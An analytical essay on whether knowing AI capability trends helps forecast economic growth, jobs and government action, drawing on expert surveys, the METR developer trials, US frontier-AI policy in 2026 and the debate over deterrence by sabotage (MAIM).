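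The scoring required several judgment calls, which Muehlhauser (2016) discusses in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and something that arrived in 2005 would have counted as a miss. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. Some forecasts were very vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Nobody had asked other experts for predictions in 1967, so it is hard to judge how impressive the successes were.

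It is also unclear how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90–95% of the list to come true. Their separate list of "less likely" innovations supports that reading, because they gave those probabilities of up to 83%.

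If they were 90% sure of every item, their average Brier score was about 0.17 in computers and communication. In every other field it was at least 0.41, much worse than if they had always said 50%. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. They would then have been underconfident about computing and still overconfident about everything else. On either reading, their success with computers was no good reason to trust the rest of the list.

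### Why computing was easier

Albright's explanation is that computing had sustained trends in its underlying technologies. Falling costs let more people experiment and contribute, and their work kept the trends going. The same could be said of AI since about 2010, which is a reason to take scaling trends seriously even over fairly long periods.

Many 1967 trends in other fields didn't last. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argues that someone extrapolating the past pace of change from 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles than happened, and too little only in electronics. The essay also mentions automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible but unwanted. A forecast may therefore be right about what a machine can do but wrong about how people will use it.

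Computing forecasts may owe some of their advantage to being quantitative. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. On this evidence, a 2028 forecast of training compute has the advantages of a quantitative method and a shorter horizon over a qualitative forecast of world order in 2040.

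But working on computing doesn't guarantee a good record. Ray Kurzweil, known for extrapolating exponential trends in computing, counted 78% of his predictions as entirely correct, while a much stricter outside count gave him 7%. The two counts may cover different predictions, but a gap that large must also come from how the scorers treated vague or partly correct claims. A reader who sees only one figure learns very little about how far to trust him.

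*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared Americans' predictions with what happened, offers the closest historical parallel to an AI strategy argument. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped weakly at best, and expertise in the particular technology didn't help at all. Those forecasters had nothing like today's data on computing power, so modern AI researchers may well predict the technology better, but such data wouldn't have helped much in predicting its effects.

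## How far does knowledge of AI progress help predict the economy?

The Americans whose forecasts Wise studied predicted technology better than they predicted its effects. The same could happen with AI. Someone who knew exactly what models could do in 2030 would still have to work out how fast firms would adopt them and what would hold back the rest of the economy. Most economists think this knowledge would improve their growth forecasts only slightly, but they may be underrating its value.

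### Growth with and without rapid AI progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest researched AI policy. Respondents forecast the US economy without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, and also assuming that progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. They gave each of these three scenarios a probability.

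In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents judge how widely firms will use it. On average, economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14%, moderate at 47% and slow at 39%.

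The table shows the median forecasts of annual economic growth, averaged over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

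Economists and AI experts gave the same overall forecast for 2030. They differed most about 2050 in the scenario where AI progresses rapidly. The economy would double in about 20 years at the growth rate economists expected, and in under 14 at the rate AI experts expected. The AI experts also expected higher unemployment in that scenario (8% against 6%) and a lower income for the typical household ($95,000 against $100,000). They apparently thought that less of the growth would reach ordinary workers.

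Aschenbrenner suggests growth could reach 30% a year, far above both. Even if AI progressed rapidly, the typical AI expert gave only about a 10% chance that growth around 2050 would exceed 9.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' main reasons for expecting modest effects. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, chips and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars could also cancel out some of the gains. Respondents who expected the most growth thought AI would bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

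Nobody can score these forecasts before 2030. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The forecasting page displayed historical data prominently, so respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Two people may forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI progress, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Each may also be unsure about both. Karger and colleagues measure how much each of these contributes to the variance of growth forecasts (the average squared distance from their mean).

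The researchers fit one probability distribution to each person's overall forecasts and another to their forecasts for rapid progress. From these two, they work out the person's implied forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Then they pool everyone's distributions and divide up the variance of the pooled distribution.

Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if rapid progress happens and 0.6 points if it doesn't.

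Averaging the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of rapid progress. Pooled growth is 7.6% if it happens, because A gave it four times B's probability and so counts four times as much, and 2.24% if it doesn't. The variance that comes from not knowing which will happen is therefore

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

Part of this variance comes from disagreement about AI. With the pooled growth rates, A's 40% implies expected growth of 4.38% and B's 10% implies 2.78%, and the variance of those two numbers is 0.65. The other 4.74 comes from A's and B's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress.

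The forecasters would still be uncertain about growth if they knew how fast AI would progress. The total variance is about 6.05. Their own uncertainty about growth contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.47, and the differences between their forecasts for the same scenario, such as A's 8% and B's 6%, contribute 0.19.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Invented pair | Economists, 2030 | AI experts, 2030 |
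|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth, given AI progress | 8% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given AI progress | 3% | 16.1% | 14.3% |

The top two rows together show the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone learned whether AI progress would be rapid. That share would be 89% for the invented pair, but only about 5% for the real economists and about 6% for the AI experts. If the economists learned that progress would definitely be rapid, they would become less certain about growth in 2030, and the standard deviation of their pooled forecasts would rise from about 1.5 percentage points to 2.0.

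Economists disagree about the chance of rapid AI progress, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them put it at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. This disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would make little difference to growth by 2030. The variance figures imply an average difference of about one percentage point, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth. By contrast, the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranges from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

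If rapid progress added 15 points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would change expected growth by two points. The small share attributed to AI progress therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI has modest effects. If they are wrong, knowing how fast AI will progress helps predict the economy much more than they think.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

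Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared 14 published forecasts and came to the opposite view, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The forecasts range from an extra 0.07% of growth a year, in a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to an extra 30% in a model from Epoch AI. Cunningham thinks they differ mainly because they assume different rates of AI progress.

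Acemoglu's calculation makes this plausible. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of the labour cost of each automated task cuts total labour costs by about 1.2%. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, productivity rises by 0.71% over the decade. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and firms automated all of them, the same method would give about 9%, 13 times as much.

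But 9% in a decade is still far below the 18% a year that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get when they assume full automation within 20 years. Their model allows abundant machines to replace scarce labour throughout the economy, while Acemoglu adds up cost savings on individual tasks. So the forecasts also differ in their economics, although economists may well choose a model based on how capable they expect AI to become. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts to three assumptions, starting with which jobs AI can automate.

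A model's output may differ from its author's own forecast. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch AI's model, says he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next decade, partly because the model may be wrong.

Cunningham compared papers that each assume different AI, whereas Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume the same AI and found that they still disagreed, so both findings can be true. The typical economist in the survey expected 3.5% growth, while Korinek and Suh's model gives 18%. Different assumptions about AI may explain part of this gap. AI does most tasks better than people in the survey's rapid scenario, but it does every task in the model's fully automated economy, so no remaining human task can hold back growth.

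Karger and colleagues mention a related weakness in their method, which is that respondents may have imagined different AI when they read the same description. One might have pictured AI that barely fits the rapid scenario and another AI far beyond it, and the researchers would then count the gap in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. They think this matters little, because respondents' written explanations suggest that most read the scenarios similarly. But they acknowledge that the survey may have missed people who expect the very fastest progress.

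Combining the slow and moderate scenarios could have a similar effect. About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from forecasts for the combined scenario, where an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress can seem to disagree about the economic effects of AI. Combining the scenarios probably explains very little of the 16.1%, since the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 points apart.

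A second group of respondents, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, provides some support for Karger and colleagues. The panel answered a short version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey, but forecast almost the same growth for 2030. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's AI experts again expected more growth by 2050 than its economists did, at 6% compared with 4%.

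On balance, Cunningham's argument explains much of the enormous range in published models, but it doesn't show that better AI forecasts would bring economists into agreement. The AI experts also disagree about AI's economic effects. In their forecasts of how many Americans will be working or looking for work in 2050, this disagreement accounted for 62% of the variance, while disagreement about AI progress accounted for less than 1%.

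### Hinton and the radiologists

Some economic claims by AI researchers are now old enough to check. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

Hospitals have hired more radiologists since then. In May 2025, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI extensively in radiology, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

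Suppose radiologists spend 40% of their time reading images and AI takes over all of that work. Each radiologist can then handle about 1.7 times as many scans. Hospitals need 40% fewer radiologists if the number of scans stays the same, but the same number if cheaper, faster scans raise demand by two-thirds. Hinton knew how quickly image recognition was improving, but his advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order.

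Hinton's forecast is famous partly because it failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI researchers get such forecasts wrong. But it shows that even a mostly correct technical forecast can be a poor basis for career advice. A student who followed his advice in 2016 and avoided radiology would have missed a decade of strong demand.

### A speed-up that experts wrongly expected

Economists and AI specialists both made forecasts of the result of a trial by METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, so the two groups can be compared directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether to allow AI.

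The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, so a task that would have taken an hour without it took about 71 minutes. Economists had predicted about 37 minutes, and so had machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. The programmers had expected 46 minutes, and even afterwards they thought AI had saved them time.

Both groups of experts knew how the trial worked and had an incentive to be accurate. They may have relied too much on earlier studies, which had found that AI made programmers faster, often on simple, artificial tasks. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of their trial contributed to the slowdown, and warned that many such features were specific to its setting. The result applied to people who already knew a complicated project very well, and Becker and colleagues did not claim that it would hold for other work or future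 models.

Neither the machine-learning experts' knowledge of AI nor the economists' knowledge of economics gave them a visible advantage here. But this was only one question, and both groups probably made the same mistake about it, so the trial is weak evidence about which group is better at forecasting the effects of AI in general.

The slowdown probably didn't last. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. But the figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, though it thinks AI probably helped more than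 it had a year earlier.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests larger gains but is no easier to interpret. In a May survey by METR (2026), workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had judged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The first trial showed that people's impressions are poor evidence of how productive they are, but the increase in their estimates over the year may still be informative.

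In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even on Kwa's assumptions, eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers do more than write code. The effect on national income is probably smaller still, since most of the economy lies outside AI companies.

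A reader in July 2025 who took the slowdown as proof that AI doesn't help programmers would have made the same kind of mistake as the experts, extending a result beyond the conditions that produced it. A forecast about AI and productivity should therefore include a date and a description of the work, as well as a number.

### Entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei knows more than almost anyone about what the next models will be able to do, but his forecast also depends on how quickly firms reorganise, whether cheaper work creates new demand and where displaced workers go.

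In April 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that people should listen to economists on this subject. LeCun, like Amodei, built his reputation on AI, so his reply is advice about whom to trust and provides no evidence about jobs. The advice is sensible because economists have studied how earlier technologies affected employment, but it gives no reason to think they know how capable AI will be.

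The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. For workers aged 20 to 24, they expected 9.5%, or 11% after rapid progress. Even the AI experts' median forecast for 2050 after rapid progress, 8%, was below the bottom of Amodei's range. But Amodei said only that AI "could" have these effects, and a median forecast of 5% is compatible with some chance of 10%.

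Young workers in jobs that AI can do are the first place to look for the effect he predicted.

| Study | Place | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025 | United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell 13% relative to others |
| The same authors, August 2026 | United States | The gap had reached 19%, with no widespread displacement |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025 | Denmark | Similar declines for young workers, but no link to which firms had adopted AI |
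| Gimbel and colleagues, 2025 | United States | The overall mix of occupations was broadly stable |
| Davis, 2026 | United States | Employment in exposed sectors lagged the rest of the economy, but wages there didn't fall |
| Banque de France, October 2026 | France | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount |

In November 2026, Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so employers may be hiring fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a general slowdown. If AI were replacing young workers directly, the decline should be larger at firms that use it, but Humlum and Vestergaard didn't find this in Denmark.

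The evidence so far fits a moderate version of Amodei's warning better than the full one. Young people in jobs exposed to AI seem to be worse off in several countries, and the American gap has grown. But a 19% gap in the most exposed jobs is much smaller than the loss he warned of, half of all entry-level office jobs, and nothing like that loss has appeared in overall employment. His deadline is more than three years away, and the forecast could still come true late in that period if AI keeps improving quickly.

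LeCun's advice looks good so far, because economists' more modest expectations have been closer to what has happened. But the test has been short, and most people expected small effects in this period anyway. The economists' view would look just as good now even if large job losses were going to start in 2028.

### When economists lean too heavily on history

Economists can also be overconfident if they assume that AI will affect the economy no more and no faster than earlier technologies did. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman, the chief economics correspondent of the New York Times, who wrote that economists had often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". Casselman added that most still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but that they had recently started to take seriously the possibility that it soon could.

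In July, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that Axios printed in full. They warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution". Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (*We are driving in the fog*, 2026) that it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next.

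This is a statement about what could happen, so economists can sign it even if they think such a transformation is unlikely. Nearly 2,000 people signed within days, including technology investors and politicians, but the number of signatures isn't evidence of how probable the transformation is. The signatures do show that many prominent economists think the range of possible outcomes is very wide, which readers couldn't learn from the 2.5% median forecast alone.

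Historical growth rates are still the right place to start. US growth has stayed within a fairly narrow range for decades, despite computers and the internet, and people have often expected new technologies to have an effect sooner than they did. The economists' analogies also have some detail behind them. For example, productivity gains from electricity took about 30 years to appear, partly because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well.

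Analogies with earlier technologies such as electricity are weaker if AI speeds up its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI might plan a factory's reorganisation, write the software and train the staff, which an electric motor couldn't do. We don't know whether it would do so quickly, and laws, contracts and buildings will still change slowly. But past delays came partly from a shortage of skilled people, which AI may reduce in a way that electricity didn't.

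Economists' forecasts of AI progress already look too cautious. They gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, but METR's 27-hour figure for public models suggests that AI may have already passed the programming standard that scenario set for 2030. Progress could still be slow overall, because METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs and the scenario also covers robots. But superforecasters and AI specialists have also mostly underestimated AI since 2022, which is a reason for economists to raise their probabilities of moderate and rapid progress.

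There is also some evidence that adoption has been faster than people expected. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the superforecasters' revenue forecast for the end of 2026. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, so it is more direct evidence for the economic part of the argument than a benchmark score is. Still, the companies' combined revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of US national income, and some of it comes from abroad.

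An economist can use this evidence without assuming that growth will follow the trend in AI performance. The survey's figures for 2050 are 2.5% growth overall, a 14% chance of rapid AI progress, and 3.5% growth if that progress happens. Together, they imply growth of about 2.3% without rapid progress. If the economist raises the chance of rapid progress to 60% and leaves the growth figures for the two cases unchanged, the overall forecast rises to 3.0%.

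Now suppose the economist also thinks there is a one in ten chance that rapid progress would produce the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's model. Expected growth after rapid progress rises from 3.5% to about 5%, and the overall forecast becomes 3.9%. Without the higher probability of rapid progress, the same change would have raised the forecast only from 2.5% to 2.7%. Better AI forecasts can justify the 60% probability of rapid progress, but to justify the one in ten chance of 18% growth, the economist needs evidence about how firms and workers respond when machines can do most of their tasks.

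## How far does knowledge of AI progress help predict what governments will do?

Knowing how fast AI is improving helps predict that governments will take an interest in it, but is much less useful for predicting what they will do. That also depends on what leaders believe, what their laws and agencies allow, and how other countries react.

Writers on AI strategy base four main political claims on capability trends. They expect the US government to take over frontier AI (the most capable models) and China to race for superintelligence too. They think even a small lead will give the winner decisive power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that rivals will deter one another from trying to win, much as nuclear powers deter one another from attacking.

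| Claim | What capability trends contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The US government takes over frontier AI | When models might alarm officials | Whether officials agree on the danger, have the power and staff to act, and prefer a takeover to rules |
| China is racing for superintelligence | How close Chinese models are | What Chinese leaders believe and want |
| A small lead is decisive | How big the lead is | Whether the leader can field new weapons in time, whether the rival's nuclear forces survive, and what allies do |
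| Rivals deter each other through sabotage | How much hardware there is to attack | Whether each side can detect a dangerous project and would risk war to stop it |

### What Washington did

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the leading AI companies would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and democracies would form a coalition. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI hacked critical systems or helped novices make biological weapons.

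In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the predictions in *Situational Awareness* with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones had not happened. The AI labs had not merged into a national project, Congress had not appropriated trillions for AI, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some things had moved in the opposite direction, including export controls, which had loosened. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines fall in 2027–28 or later.

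Within weeks, the government became much more involved. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order tells national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to let developers ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. The order also says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause that NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies as the order's most important.

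On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the company's new model, Claude Fable 5. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the action forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the decision as "entirely arbitrary". Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently prompted the action. The government had done no formal testing.

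Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The government reportedly finished its framework for testing models in August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

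Aschenbrenner deserves credit here. Before June, the political record pointed towards deregulation. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in May 2025 his administration scrapped a rule that would have put export controls on the files containing a trained model. But someone who knew that models were about to become very good at hacking had a reason to expect a reversal, and Aschenbrenner had named hacking as one of the triggers.

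He has been wrong so far about the form of state involvement. He begins the chapter by dismissing plans for AI governance, including licensing, as a "category error", but licensing is the closest description of what the government has done. Knowledge of AI gave him good reason to expect heavy state involvement, but whether that would mean a merged national project depended on Congress, the courts and the companies.

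Knowing the law wouldn't have been enough to predict the outcome either. Just Security points out that the administration needed a statute, existing or new, to lawfully impose a licensing system. An essay in the Harvard Law Review treats the export rules as a strained fit for what Commerce did to Anthropic. But the models were still unavailable for 19 days. A forecaster who looked only at the government's clear legal powers would have underestimated what it could get a company to do.

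Aschenbrenner's coalition of democracies looks less likely than the rest of his forecast. A ban on foreign users gives allies a reason to want models that Washington can't switch off. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the new restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

Two of Aschenbrenner's critics were more reliable on politics than on AI. *The AI guys meet national security*, a 2024 response to his essay, accuses him of imagining a "political singularity", in which America's polarised politics and slow regulators stop mattering by about 2027. That was a good objection, and nothing since suggests that politics or regulators have stopped mattering. But the response also calls it an "overwhelming likelihood" that the technological singularity won't happen by 2030, or ever, though its author admits to being least qualified to comment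 on the technology. Kannegieter claimed in 2024 that language models "can't reason", partly because GPT-4 failed at arithmetic with long numbers. Models have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

### Is China in the same race?

Aschenbrenner also predicted in June 2024, as Axios reported, that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That deadline has passed, but outsiders can hardly tell whether he was right, because a successful theft would probably stay secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. If so, the prediction may have come true without any public sign.

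The best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. This is good evidence that Chinese companies can compete, but weak evidence about what their government is trying to do. The gap could be the same whether the government is racing for superintelligence or content to follow closely.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China's leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first and then use it better than the Americans do. They would then have good reason to spy on American labs but little reason to attack them. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

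Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise recommends that the United States prepare for a long competition over adoption rather than a short race to AGI.

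These are American interpretations of a secretive government, and Mazarr allows that Chinese views could change if a clear threshold became visible. The interpretations are still better evidence about Chinese intentions than any benchmark score. A strategist who is 90% sure that Chinese developers will stay close behind may reasonably be only 50% sure that Beijing is aiming for superintelligence.

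### What a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give a reason in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. If AI takes over AI research completely, which they call an "intelligence recursion", the leader might pull far ahead and use its superhuman AI scientists to invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes the last step in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a country still able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. It can keep that ability without AGI of its own by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, using decoys, choosing its moves at random or even smuggling bombs into the attacker's territory.

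An attacker would have to defeat all of this on the first attempt, without a realistic test. Suppose a first strike has to destroy 300 weapons and has a 99.9% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one weapon survives. They might not be independent, since a single cyberattack on the command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon suggests keeping that system off any network, but admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash a country's leaders.

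Fearon seems right that a lead in AI research is far from enough to make a first strike safe. But "AGI will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution" is very firm wording for a claim about machines nobody has built.

Mazarr adds that leaders would need years to turn many advances into advantages, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make things. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps over a longer period than some people think. This forecast about AI deserves the same scrutiny as Aschenbrenner's forecasts about politics. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so many small steps could still add up to a large change within a year or two.

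Hendrycks and Khoja report that in 2025 their critics put the gap between the two countries at a matter of months, and it is still some months. Whatever help AI now gives American researchers hasn't let them pull far ahead. This is a modest reason to doubt that today's small lead is already very valuable, but it doesn't refute the argument about recursion, which concerns research without people.

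A mistaken belief in a decisive lead could be dangerous too. Mueller argues that the decision to attack depends on what leaders think a rival is about to achieve. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) says that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race. A forecaster therefore has to predict both what AI will be able to do and what leaders will believe about it.

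### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any country that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the cold war. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents say they expect it to become "the default regime".

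Trends in computing support one premise, which is that frontier AI projects have physical targets to attack. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and too hot to hide underground easily.

The other premises concern spying and the willingness to attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). As Mazarr summarises their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

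Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to automate its AI research. The other side's spies would detect this 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when it isn't happening. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is true is

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

so about two alarms in three are false. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. The specialists don't agree on the remedy. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty, while Miles Brundage thinks that speed is itself the danger.

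Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD by requiring each side to be ready to strike first. Under MAD, neither side gains by striking first, because the other can retaliate even after a surprise attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They name the start of an intelligence recursion as a threshold, and say that most projections have the recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that vague threats can work too, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack and no rival has tested exactly which attacks would provoke one. They also blame much of the instability on the race itself, which would exist without MAIM.

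Some of these replies are good, especially the one about vague threats. But if MAIM works differently from MAD, then the decades without a nuclear war are no evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. The Iranian comparison doesn't help much, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to fire back, and China and the United States both have them.

The two sides also disagree about defences. Mazarr wants countries to harden and disperse their AI infrastructure so that nobody gains by attacking it, while Hendrycks and Khoja want them to avoid hardening that rivals could see as an escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to worry about hardening under MAIM: if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. It also predicts that deterrence will slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. Mazarr says neither Washington nor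 Beijing seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms, so the prediction that it will become the default has little support yet.

### C. P. Snow's ten years

People with technical knowledge have made confident predictions about arms races before. In December 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist, gave American scientists a speech called *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He told them that either the nuclear powers would accept limits on their weapons, starting with a test ban, or the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. In the second case, he said, it was "not a risk but a certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

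Snow was right that China would soon have the bomb, which it first tested in 1964. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground, and the Soviet stockpile grew about sevenfold during the 1960s. No nuclear weapon went off in that decade except in a test.

He reasoned statistically that if enough countries have enough bombs, accident, folly or madness will sooner or later set one off. Given enough time, this is true of any risk that stays well above zero, but the chance of it happening within ten years depends on the yearly risk. A 99% chance within ten years requires a risk of about 37% a year. At 2% a year, the chance is only 18%. Physicists couldn't use their knowledge of how to make plutonium to work out how often officers and presidents make fatal mistakes.

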